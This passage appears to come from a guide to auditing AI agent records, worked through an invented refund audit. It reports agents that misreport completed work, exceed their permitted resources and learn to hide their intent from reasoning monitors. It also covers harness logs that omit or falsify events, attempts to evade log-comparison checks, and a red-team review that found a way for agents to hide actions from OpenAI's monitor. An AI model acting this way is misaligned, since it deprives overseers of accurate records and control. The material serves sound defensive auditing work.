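No single step in a transcript can show that nobody approved a refund. The EAIR certificate doesn't suit this kind of finding well, because it requires a quotation, and there is nothing to quote when something didn't happen. Sometimes an auditor can quote the place where the missing thing should have been. For example, when an assistant asked a finance specialist for information on an employee's behalf, the Auditor Agent cited the request, which included nothing about what the employee had permission to see.

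To support a finding that an approval is missing, the auditor has to describe a search of the approval log rather than cite a single record, because the approval could be anywhere in the log. The description should give the log and period searched, the search terms, the results, and the evidence that the log is complete for that period, as Zhao's rule for absences requires.

The auditor should also try the same search on an approval known to exist. If the log stores amounts in pence, a search for exactly 165 will miss an entry of 16500, and every approved refund will look like a violation. Saving the output next to the query also helps, because it would expose an AI reader that, like Grok, reached its verdict before any results arrived.

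### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

In the invented refund audit, some customers received two £90 refunds for the same order. Suppose one transcript shows that, just before the payments, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "Two refunds of £90 will not need approval." The quotation is in the cited record and appears to show that the agent split the refund to avoid approval, but it is harder to say whether it establishes that motive.

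A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is often not faithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and the models frequently based their answers on it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Reasoning can also be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

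*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found cases where the model made up a plausible argument for a given answer. The researchers could see this in their trace of the model's computation, but not in the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that this can fool a reader because the written reasoning may contain everything needed to reach the answer even when the model answers directly from the prompt.

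However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So a long plan that the agent could not have carried out without writing it down is probably better evidence than a one-line remark. The remark about approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting a refund in two takes little reasoning.

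Innocent-looking reasoning is also weak evidence that an agent behaved well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning during training. Under too much optimisation pressure, the agent learned to hide its intent and kept exploiting flaws in its objective.

An auditor with access to the agent can test a stated motive. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factor given as decisive in the agent's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. For the refund agent, the auditor could raise the approval limit to £200 in a test copy and repeat the case several times. If the agent still splits a £180 refund, avoiding approval is a poor explanation. If it stops, the limit probably affects its behaviour, although this doesn't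 prove why it split the refund in the original run.

Records can often show what an agent knew, which may be all the reader needs. In the $40 cap case, the billing agent had read the customer's total before it paid. Ma and colleagues call this "informed noncompliance", and the conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. Similarly, the refund report could state as findings that the agent made two £90 payments and that its reasoning mentioned approval just beforehand. The claim that it split the refund to avoid approval should remain a lead.

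### A reference for the refund audit

To repair the finding about order 7730, the auditor first cites the payment ledger, which shows that £165 left the company's account at 14:03:31 on 11 June. The other half of the finding, the missing approval, needs a search:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Part of the finding it supports | No supervisor approved the refund after the agent asked and before it paid |
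| Run and step | R-08841, step 7: the agent asks for approval at 14:02:10 |
| Record and writer | Approval log; the approval system adds an entry when a signed-in supervisor approves a refund |
| Fingerprint of the file | SHA-256 hash beginning b40d |
| Search | Approvals of £165 or more for customer C-2291, from 14:02:10 to 14:03:31 |
| Result | No entries |
| Evidence that the log is complete | The system numbers its entries, and there is no gap between 13:00 and 15:00 that day |
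| Check on the search | The same search for a refund approved at 13:40 found its approval |
| Evidence against the finding | A supervisor approved £165 for this customer at 14:21:05 |

The refund still broke the policy, which requires approval before payment. But a supervisor approved it later, so the original wording, "without approval", was wrong. The finding should read: "The agent paid a £165 refund on order 7730 about 18 minutes before a supervisor approved it."

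## Can the record be trusted?

The repaired finding about order 7730 is only as reliable as the two records it cites, the payment ledger and a search of the approval log. If the approval system had failed to store an approval at 14:03, the same search would find nothing, and a compliant refund would look like a violation. Records can also be falsified, as transcripts were in the Hugging Face incident. An audit report therefore has to state who wrote each record it relies on and who could have changed it.

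### The harness is usually the only writer

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the harness itself wrote. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A second vendor's model also found no such record. No person re-judged this particular result. The sample is mostly coding agents with public source code, so an auditor of a customer-service agent should ask its operator who writes the log.

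A harness can omit events from its record without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection, so it looks complete and orderly. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, either because of this rule or because the harness had rejected a value in the call. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

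It helps to keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that harness code write each audit record there, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The design assumes that an attacker can't modify the harness. It protects the record from the agent and from a malicious web page that influences the agent, but not from a fault like SWE-agent's.

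### What hash chains and signatures can show

Operators often protect a log with a hash chain. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A digital signature shows that the holder of the signing key vouched for the entries. However, the key holder could produce a new chain and sign it. Neither method is much use against this unless an outside party holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of an earlier fingerprint to compare with.

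With that checkpoint, the auditor can establish the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the checkpoint. The log may still be incomplete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes tamper-evident audit trails as records in which later changes, deletions and gaps can be detected. But a hash chain reveals a missing entry only if that entry was once in the log. If the harness never recorded a refund, the chain will show no break where that entry should be.

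As a test, Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

### A signed log with an email missing

The same problem appears in State E, the last state of Zhao's invented email case. The agent's log has a hash chain and a signature, and both pass verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account.

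The harness may have failed to log the fourth email, or the agent may have sent it by a route the log doesn't cover. A person could also have used the agent's account. The authorization server has no grant for this email, which suggests a violation, but policy P-7 only covers emails that the agent sent. Zhao's verdict is therefore undecidable until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could have determined who sent the email.

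The signature was no help in finding the fourth email. The auditor found it by comparing two logs with different writers.

### Why one party's records cannot support the claim

Zhao proves that this limitation doesn't depend on how good the auditor is. The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter those entries. A decision rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

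Suppose the claim is that every email the agent sent had a valid grant, and the auditor has only the agent's log. The argument, which Zhao calls the same-records lemma, goes as follows:

1. In one possible March, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The log lists *a* and *b*, and the claim is true.
2. In another possible March, the agent also sent email *c* without a grant, and the log omits it. The log again lists *a* and *b*, but the claim is false.
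3. The auditor receives the same log in both cases, so any rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second March, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule has to return "undecidable".

The coverage corollary extends this to any set of records. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records the auditor reads, a sound rule can never return "supported". The proof takes any history in which the claim is true, adds one violation that the audited party leaves out, and applies the lemma.

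The integrity corollary adds signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints to the agent's log. Email *c* never entered the log, so the entries, hash chain, signature and any checkpoint an outside party stored are the same in both versions of March. The log verifies in both versions, and the auditor still can't tell them apart.

A gateway log changes the result because *c* appears in it, so the two versions of March now produce different records. If the gateway's entry identifies the agent as the sender, and a complete grant log contains no grant for *c*, the verdict is "contradicted".

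The corollaries state only the minimum an auditor needs. A second log may not be enough, since the agent might be able to send email without going through the gateway. The model also assumes that the audited party never invents an action, which favours that party. Dropping that assumption would not make a log with a single writer sufficient, because the two versions of March would still be possible.

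### What readers notice in a single record

The lemma leaves open whether a careful reader would at least become suspicious. Dai and colleagues measured this with a benchmark in which five harnesses ran fourteen coding tasks twice each, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs in public software. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5.

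Models from three vendors then served as examiners. Each examiner received the record of one run, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written. It had to name the fault that the agent had worked on and quote its evidence. In a separate test, it had to judge whether someone had altered the record. For that test, Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 records. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions could not reliably pick the altered one. Human volunteers did versions of the same tasks.

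| Reader | Named the fault | Own citations it called corroborated | Citations the program labelled corroborated | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

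Records are useful, since examiners who saw only the final code named the fault in 17% of runs or fewer. But all three examiners overrated their evidence, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. The label "corroborated" was also lenient, because it covered anything except the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of citations led to something written outside the harness, which was always the test output or the code changes. These can show what was wrong with the code and how it changed, but the examiners had only the harness's account of what happened in between.

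None of the readers was good at detecting alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. The human panel raised few false alarms but missed nearly two thirds of the alterations.

Omissions were particularly hard to notice. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether a record was a faithful account of the run, Claude called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. For DeepSeek, the figures were 8 of 14 and 11 of 14. Both did much better with the invented sentence, which Claude caught every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14. A reader can doubt an added sentence, such as a claim that the tests passed when the record contains no test output, but a missing reply leaves no such claim to check.

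The AI reader in the invented refund audit has the same weakness. It can flag a suspicious refund only if the harness recorded it in the transcript.

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues propose a "second writer", a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Every harness has to send requests to a model and act on its environment by running programs or changing files, so they placed a separate logging process at both points. It writes to a ledger that only accepts new entries, and a public service timestamps the latest one.

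A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record is an entry that someone invented or changed.

The strictest test covered 84 runs of GPT-5.5 across three harnesses, and Dai and colleagues fixed every comparison rule before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing invented or changed entries. It reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered records, correctly, because SWE-agent had again dropped tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too loose, Dai and colleagues also compared 199 unaltered records from this test and an earlier one with the ledgers of the wrong runs, and the program flagged every record.

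The earlier test used 115 altered records in five formats, and the comparison found 109 of the alterations. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the ledger, so the rules need a list of exemptions, which makes the false-alarm rate harder to interpret. The program flagged 37 of 115 clean records with the exemptions named in advance, but only one after the researchers had read these records and added exemptions. The figure of none in 84 is more convincing because nobody could adjust the rules afterwards.

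It matters that a program makes the comparison. The examiners were no better at naming the fault when they received the ledger along with the record. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger helped the examiners spot alterations.

### What a second writer can miss

A second writer can record only what reaches it. The ledger of model traffic shows what was sent, but what was sent may be false. In one test, a harness wrote a false test result in its own record and sent the same result to the model, so the ledger contained it too. Only the log of what the programs had done exposed the false results, in all 11 runs where the harness had substituted one. That log held each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the exit code is the only outside evidence for that output.

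Dai and colleagues also tested the comparison against a model that knew all the rules and tried to add entries that would escape detection. The original check missed 35 of the model's 100 attempts. After the first 50, they repaired the rule. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised some false alarms on one harness. An operator who relies on a fixed set of comparison rules should expect to revise them.

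The largest assumption is that the operator running the ledger is honest. If the operator could rewrite the ledger, the auditor would need a copy held by somebody else. In the test with 84 runs, the model provider had stored its own copy of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. In a later test with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies for fewer than three quarters of the calls.

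All of this comes from five harnesses, one operator and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems would be much harder to cover.

### Evidence from outside the agent

HarnessAudit, a system by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), collects its evidence from channels that the agent can't manipulate. It tests agents on 210 simulated tasks, such as handling refunds or reviewing insurance requests. Each task has a written specification of the tools, files and contacts each agent may use. The agents see their goal and their tools, but not the audit rules.

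While the agents work, the system records their tool calls, their access to resources and their messages to one another. In most tasks the tools act on a database created for that run, and HarnessAudit keeps a copy of the database's final state. A program loads the hidden rules and looks for violations only after the run has ended.

The extra evidence matters because successful runs can contain many violations that a check of the final answers would miss. In a harness called OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task-completion score of seven models, 0.74 out of 1, but scored only 0.17 for staying within the resources it was allowed to use.

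HarnessAudit's evidence is independent of the agent, but not entirely of the harness. For OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, it reconstructs the run from session files that the harness wrote. If one of these harnesses left a tool call out of its session file, the program that looks for violations would never receive it. The database copy would still show a changed order, but probably not that the agent had read a customer file without permission, because reading does not change the data.

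### Cost and privacy

An operator may object that a second writer costs money and creates another store of private data. The software can be small. Dai and colleagues needed about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. Their ledger took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version.

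These figures exclude the cost of running the ledger and preventing the harness from accessing it. A busy company also needs to know that the ledger won't drop entries or slow the agent down. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* rightly treats completeness and speed under real load as a separate question from whether anyone can alter a log.

The privacy objection is stronger. A second full copy of a customer-service agent's traffic gives attackers another place to steal everything customers wrote to it. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read them and how long the operator keeps them. For a claim about refunds, those fields might be the amount, the time, the order number and the account that requested the payment. This narrow record can reveal a missing refund but not an invented sentence in a chat.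 The operator has to decide which claims are important enough to justify a fuller copy.

For many consequential actions, the company already has a second record made outside the agent's harness. Banks record payments and mail gateways record deliveries whether or not an agent is involved, and using those records in an audit takes little effort. If nothing outside the harness recorded an action, the auditor should say so in the report.

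### The payment ledger as a second writer

In the invented refund audit, the payment system's ledger does this job. The report can set out who stands behind each record in a short table, here with invented details:

| Record | Who writes it | Who could change it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The harness | The operator's engineers | Whether the harness logged every refund |
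| Payment ledger | The payment system | Finance staff, who can add correcting entries | Whether anyone approved the payment |
| Approval log | The approval system | The system's administrators | What happened during the missing hour |
| Bank statement | The bank | Nobody at the company | Which order each payment was for |

The auditor first compares the ledger's total for June with the bank statement, because the company runs the payment system and could in principle alter its ledger. The totals agree. The auditor then looks for an agent log for each of the 20,000 refunds above £100 in the ledger, and finds 19,400 logs. With only the agent logs, the auditor would have had no reason to think that the other 600 refunds existed.

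The auditor also checks that every refund logged as paid appears in the ledger. This would reveal an agent that told customers their money was on its way when no payment had left the account. In this audit, every logged payment has a matching entry.

In the payment system, the agent has its own account that no member of staff can use, and the ledger records the account behind each payment. The auditor can therefore attribute all 600 unmatched payments to the agent, which avoids the difficulty raised by the fourth email. The auditor must also confirm that the agent has no other way to pay refunds, such as a separate system for card payments, because the ledger would not record those refunds.

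An auditor can't tell from the ledger whether a supervisor approved the 600 refunds before they were paid, because the transcripts that would link each payment to its approval are gone.

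## How should the report describe what was not inspected?

The gaps in the invented refund audit include the 600 refunds without an agent log and the 18,400 surviving transcripts that nobody read. If the report describes the violations but not these gaps, readers may assume that the auditor inspected everything.

### Five levels of coverage

An agent's activity can drop out of view at several points. The harness may never record it, or someone may lose the record. The operator may have a record and not hand it over. The auditor may receive it without screening it, or an AI reader may screen it without any person reading it. These are the figures for the refund audit:

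| Level | Runs (invented) | Share of all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Happened: the payment ledger lists the refund | 20,000 | 100% |
| Recorded: an agent log survives | 19,400 | 97% |
| Supplied: the auditor received the log | 19,400 | 97% |
| Screened: the AI reader processed the transcript | 19,400 | 97% |
| Read: a person read the transcript | 1,000 | 5% |

The report should give the level of inspection, the count and the total together, for example "people read the transcripts of 1,000 of the 20,000 refunds". In this audit, the auditor could truthfully claim to have covered either 97% or 5% of the refunds, depending on what "covered" means. An auditor who counted only the surviving logs could claim 100%. Many readers would take "covered 97%" to mean that people read the transcripts, but for most runs a model processed the transcript and flagged nothing.

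The level also shows what the auditor can do about a gap. If a customer disputes one of the unread refunds, the auditor can read that transcript right away. If the operator withheld a log, the auditor can ask for it again. But if the harness never wrote the log, the auditor has to rely on whatever other systems recorded.

Even a run that passes through all five levels may not get a verdict. The approval log is missing one of the 720 hours in June, and that gap left 20 refunds undecidable even though people read the transcripts of all 20 runs. An auditor who relies on several records therefore has to report the coverage of each one.

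### The review of OpenAI's monitoring system

A review published in October 2026 shows how easily readers can misunderstand a coverage figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent one employee to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) states that the resulting 61-page internal report mainly addressed how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert it.

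The evaluators estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of the relevant traffic was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, specifies that this was internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, which software uses to call OpenAI's models. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. The news outlet CNA gave the 75% to 94% range for internal agent traffic from these models without mentioning the API, so its readers could easily think the range included Codex.

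"Eligible for monitoring" is also a separate level, which would come just before "screened" in the table above, because a check can fail to run on eligible traffic. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian news article, reports that the evaluators advised the company to make sure monitoring actually takes place. Even when the check runs, a person may never look at the result. The estimate therefore doesn't show what share of traffic the system screened or what share anyone read.

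The evaluators also found weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its recent actions from the monitor. A coverage percentage based on ordinary traffic may therefore not hold for an agent that is trying to avoid monitoring.

The monitoring system's coverage is separate from the review's coverage. The evaluators had access to OpenAI's code, its internal documentation and the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They examined the system as it existed on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR's warning that the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards,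 but the evaluators have not verified this. Citing the review as evidence of current coverage or successful fixes would therefore be a mistake.

The public can see much less than the evaluators did. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. If the summary doesn't mention a topic, readers can't tell whether the evaluators never examined it, chose to leave it out or had to remove it.

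There are good reasons to keep some details private, since a precise description of a weakness could help someone exploit it. METR also describes the exercise as a pilot of deep access for outside researchers, not an attempt at full public transparency. Still, a public summary can usually state that the company removed information, and roughly what kind, without revealing the weakness. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

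### Coverage within a run

The five levels are counts of whole runs, but a surviving log can still omit much of what happened during its run. Nian and colleagues define four measures for these omissions.

In an invented run of ten steps, the agent looks up an order in the first three. In the next four, it asks for approval, receives a refusal, rereads the policy and rewrites its reason. It then asks again, receives approval and pays. Six of these steps matter for the policy: the order lookup, the two requests, the refusal, the approval and the payment. The harness logged nothing from the refused attempt, and its entry for the payment has the order and time but not the amount or the account.

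| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the record, divided by all policy-relevant actions | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| Record fidelity | For each of those recorded actions, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect that survive, then the average | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 88% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases that the record shows, divided by all phases, where a phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of one kind | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
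| Gap burden | Total steps, or total time, in the phases that the record doesn't show | 4 steps |

This log has a fidelity of 88%, but it lacks the refund amount, so nobody can tell from it whether the refund was above £100. The average gives that field no more weight than the other payment fields. A list of the fields that the decision rule requires, with how often each one is present, is more useful in an audit report than an average.

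Averaging over runs can also mislead. By convention, a run with no policy-relevant actions has an action coverage rate of 100%, because there was nothing to record. If 900 of 1,000 runs contain no such actions and the harness logged none of the relevant actions in the other 100, the average will still be 90%. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the total number of relevant actions logged across all runs by the total number that occurred.

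A more basic difficulty is that all four measures compare the log with what really happened, which the log alone can't show. Without the refused attempt, the log in the example looks like an orderly run of six steps. The approval log wouldn't reveal the refusal either, because it contains only approvals. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage alone can't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that harnesses may need to mark the start and end of each phase. For real runs, an auditor needs a second writer to calculate these measures with any confidence. Without one, the report should say that the auditor doesn't know how much the log omits.

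### Counting rules

Even when the records are complete, a count depends on what the auditor treats as one instance. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) state their counting rules clearly in *AgentSWE*. They tested whether coding agents could build or improve other agents to meet a customer's requirements, then audited the records to find out why so many attempts failed.

Their appendix first lists what they read: the record of the coding agent's work, the code it delivered, and the trace of the delivered agent on test cases the coding agent had not seen. It also states what the audit leaves out. For agents built from scratch, the audit covers 270 test executions. Five coding agents, ten tasks and six cases per task would give 300, but one task, on desktop automation, recorded no traces. For changes to existing products, the audit covers the 33 of 50 runs that delivered something, so the failure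 rates for those tasks don't describe the 17 runs that delivered nothing.

Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. They counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. A later failure on unseen cases was not enough. Of the 50 runs that built an agent from scratch, 42 ended with a report, and 23 of those reports claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted six of the 23, which is 12% of the runs, 14% of the reports or 26% of the completion claims. The paper gives all four counts, so readers can calculate whichever percentage they need.

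In the product-editing tasks, a run counted if the delivered agent made a contradicted claim of completion in any of its six test cases. Of the 33 runs, 13 (39%) met this rule. But the contradictions could have occurred in as few as 13 of the 198 test executions (7%). A reader who isn't told the counting rule might think that the agents made false claims in 39% of test executions.

The refund audit mostly avoids this problem because each run contains one refund above £100. But if the paired £90 refunds turned out to break the policy, the auditor would have to say whether each pair counts as one violation or two.

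### Why the selection method matters

People found 180 violations among the 400 runs that the AI reader flagged (45%), but only 3 in a random sample of 600 unflagged runs (0.5%). The rate among flagged runs is so high because the AI reader picked runs that looked like violations. Applying that rate to all 19,400 surviving logs would give 8,730 violations, which is far too many.

A keyword search creates the same problem, but the direction of the error is harder to predict. An auditor who searches the transcripts for "override" and reads every match will tend to find unusual runs, which could make violations look more common than they are. The auditor will also miss every violation in which nobody used the word, much as the search for "sorry" missed differently worded refusals in the example from Dubois and colleagues. The violation rate among the matches could therefore be higher or lower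 than the rate for all runs, and reading more matches won't show which.

A keyword search can still show that violations occurred and give a minimum number. To estimate the violation rate across all runs, the auditor needs a sample in which every run had a known chance of selection. The auditor can get one by adding a random sample of the runs that the search did not find, as the refund auditor did with unflagged runs.

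Who draws the sample, and from what list, also matters. An operator who chooses which transcripts to supply can leave out the embarrassing ones. If the auditor samples from the operator's folder of surviving logs, the sample cannot include the 600 lost runs. In a random sample of refunds from the payment ledger, about 3% would have no log, so the auditor would discover the loss.

### What the report should disclose

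Most of these disclosures fit in a short table. The entries for the refund audit, with some further details invented, might be:

| What to disclose | The refund audit (invented) |
|---|---|
| The population, and how the auditor knows its size | 20,000 refunds above £100 that the agent paid in June 2026. The count comes from the payment ledger, whose total matches the bank statement |
| How records were selected, and by whom | The AI reader flagged 400 runs. The auditor drew 600 at random from the other 19,000. The operator chose none |
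| Excluded periods and systems | Refunds outside June, refunds of £100 or less, and refunds that staff paid themselves |
| Lost records | 600 agent logs, whose loss the operator could not explain, and one hour of the approval log |
| Questions ruled out of scope | Whether supervisors read each case before approving it, and whether the agent split refunds to avoid the limit |
| Access refused | The harness's source code, which would show which events it is supposed to log |
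| Redactions | The operator removed card numbers from the transcripts. The auditor removed customers' names from quotations |

When no independent count of the population exists, the report should say that its size is unknown and avoid giving a percentage of it.

The table should keep rows that have nothing to report, such as "The operator refused no requests", because readers can't tell from a missing row whether the auditor asked. For redactions, the report should also state whether the auditor saw the original text. Readers have more reason to trust a finding if the auditor read the full passage before redacting part of it than if the operator removed that part first.

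Sometimes a report can disclose its limited scope in a few words. METR's *Updates* page describes a similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 as a test of "a subset of" the company's monitoring and security systems. Without those words, readers might think METR had tested all of them.

### When a gap should block a conclusion

Financial auditors call this kind of gap a limitation of scope. A handbook chapter published by O'Reilly lists two causes: the organisation lacks proper accounting records, or the auditor can't carry out a necessary procedure. If the auditor can't obtain sufficient appropriate evidence as a result, they must change the opinion itself, not just mention the gap in an appendix.

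Under the relevant standard, ISA 705, as published by New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB, the type of modified opinion depends on whether the auditor found a misstatement or could not get the evidence, and on how pervasive the effects are or might be. According to a guide from Ciferi, an auditor giving a qualified opinion says that the accounts are sound "except for" a particular matter. An auditor giving an adverse opinion says that they are not fairly presented as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

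| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) leaves it to the auditor to judge whether an effect is pervasive, but gives three ways it can be. The effect may not be confined to specific parts of the accounts. It may be confined but represent, or be capable of representing, a substantial proportion of them, or, where it concerns disclosures, it may be fundamental to users' understanding. The definition includes the possible effects of misstatements that the auditor could not detect for lack of evidence, so an auditor can't treat a gap in the evidence as harmless just because nobody found a misstatement there.

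The same distinctions are useful in agent audits. The missing hour in the approval log affects 20 identifiable refunds, so an "except for" statement is enough. A harness that drops tool calls throughout the month could affect any finding that relies on its log. But losing even one transcript out of thousands may prevent the auditor from answering the main question, if that transcript is from the run that caused the incident under investigation.

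An audit of an agent can also be more precise than a single opinion on a whole set of accounts, because it gives a separate verdict for each claim. The auditor can ask whether the missing records could change each verdict. They could not change the verdict on the claim about every refund, because the confirmed violations already contradict it.

Suppose the operator claims instead that a person approved at least 98% of these refunds in time. That claim allows 400 violations, and the 600 lost runs alone could contain more, so the auditor cannot give a verdict of "supported". A claim of at least 95% allows 1,000 violations. The confirmed violations, undecidable runs and lost runs total only 803, so the lost logs would not prevent a "supported" verdict on this claim, but the auditor would still have to account for the 18,400 transcripts that nobody read.

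## How should the report state its uncertainty?

People confirmed 183 violations in the invented refund audit, but they read only 1,000 of the 20,000 runs, so the true number is probably higher. Four kinds of uncertainty affect the total, and the report needs to state each one separately because reducing one may not reduce the others.

| Source of doubt | In the refund audit (invented) | What would reduce it |
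|---|---|---|
| Sampling | People read only 600 of the 19,000 runs that the AI reader did not flag | Reading more of them |
| Reader error | The AI reader missed violations, and the people may have missed some too | Having a second person read the same runs |
| Missing records | 600 agent logs and one hour of the approval log are gone | Finding another record of the same events |
| Interpretation | A supervisor sometimes approved slightly less than the agent paid | A ruling from whoever owns the policy |

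### From 183 violations to an estimate

The auditor drew the 600 unflagged runs at random, so their violation rate of 0.5% is also the best estimate for all 19,000, which gives about 95 violations. But the sample contained only three violations, and a different random 600 could easily have contained one or six.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this doubt. It comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of samples. In the exact method, the lower limit is the violation rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain three or more violations, which is about 0.10%. The upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain three or fewer, about 1.45%. Over 19,000 runs, these limits correspond to 20 and 276 violations.

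People read all 400 flagged runs, so the 180 violations among them add no sampling doubt.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate among unflagged runs | 0.5% | 0.10% to 1.45% |
| Violations among the 19,000 unflagged runs | 95 | 20 to 276 |
| The same, plus the 180 among flagged runs | 275 | 200 to 456 |
| Share of violations that the AI reader flagged | 65% | 39% to 90% |

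The last row is the AI reader's detection rate, 180 ÷ 275. Its interval comes from dividing 180 by 456 and by 200.

Reading more unflagged runs would narrow all these intervals. If people read 2,400 and found 12 violations, the rate would still be 0.5%, but the interval for the unflagged runs would shrink to about 49 to 166 violations. The engineers repairing the agent don't need that precision, but a regulator setting a penalty for each violation might.

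The AI reader did little to make the estimate more precise. If people had instead read 1,000 of the surviving transcripts at random, they would have expected to find about 14 violations, and the interval for the total would have been roughly 150 to 450. But the AI reader gave the operator 183 identified cases to investigate, instead of 14. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct an AI judge with using them to estimate the result directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, correcting the judge was no more precise with any of the seven AI judges tested. On an easier benchmark, it was more precise.

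### Runs that the auditor could not judge

The estimate of 275 leaves out the 20 undecidable runs and the 600 lost ones. The undecidable runs could add anything from 0 to 20 violations. If the lost runs resembled the others, about 1.4% of them, or 9 runs, would be violations. But logs don't always disappear at random. A crash in the harness could destroy the log and also make the agent skip the approval, or an operator could delete the logs of the worst runs. The lost runs could therefore add as many as 600 violations.

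The report should give both figures, 9 and 600, and the assumption behind the first. It shouldn't combine them with the sampling interval into a single range. "Between 200 and 1,076 violations" would look like a statistical result, even though the last 620 come from assuming the worst about runs that nobody could judge.

The worst case matters for some verdicts, such as whether a person approved at least 95% of the refunds in time. The worst case is now 1,076 violations, including up to 276 among the unflagged runs, and the claim allows only 1,000. The auditor therefore can't call the claim supported unless the decision rule, fixed in advance, allows an assumption about the lost runs.

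### What "none found" means

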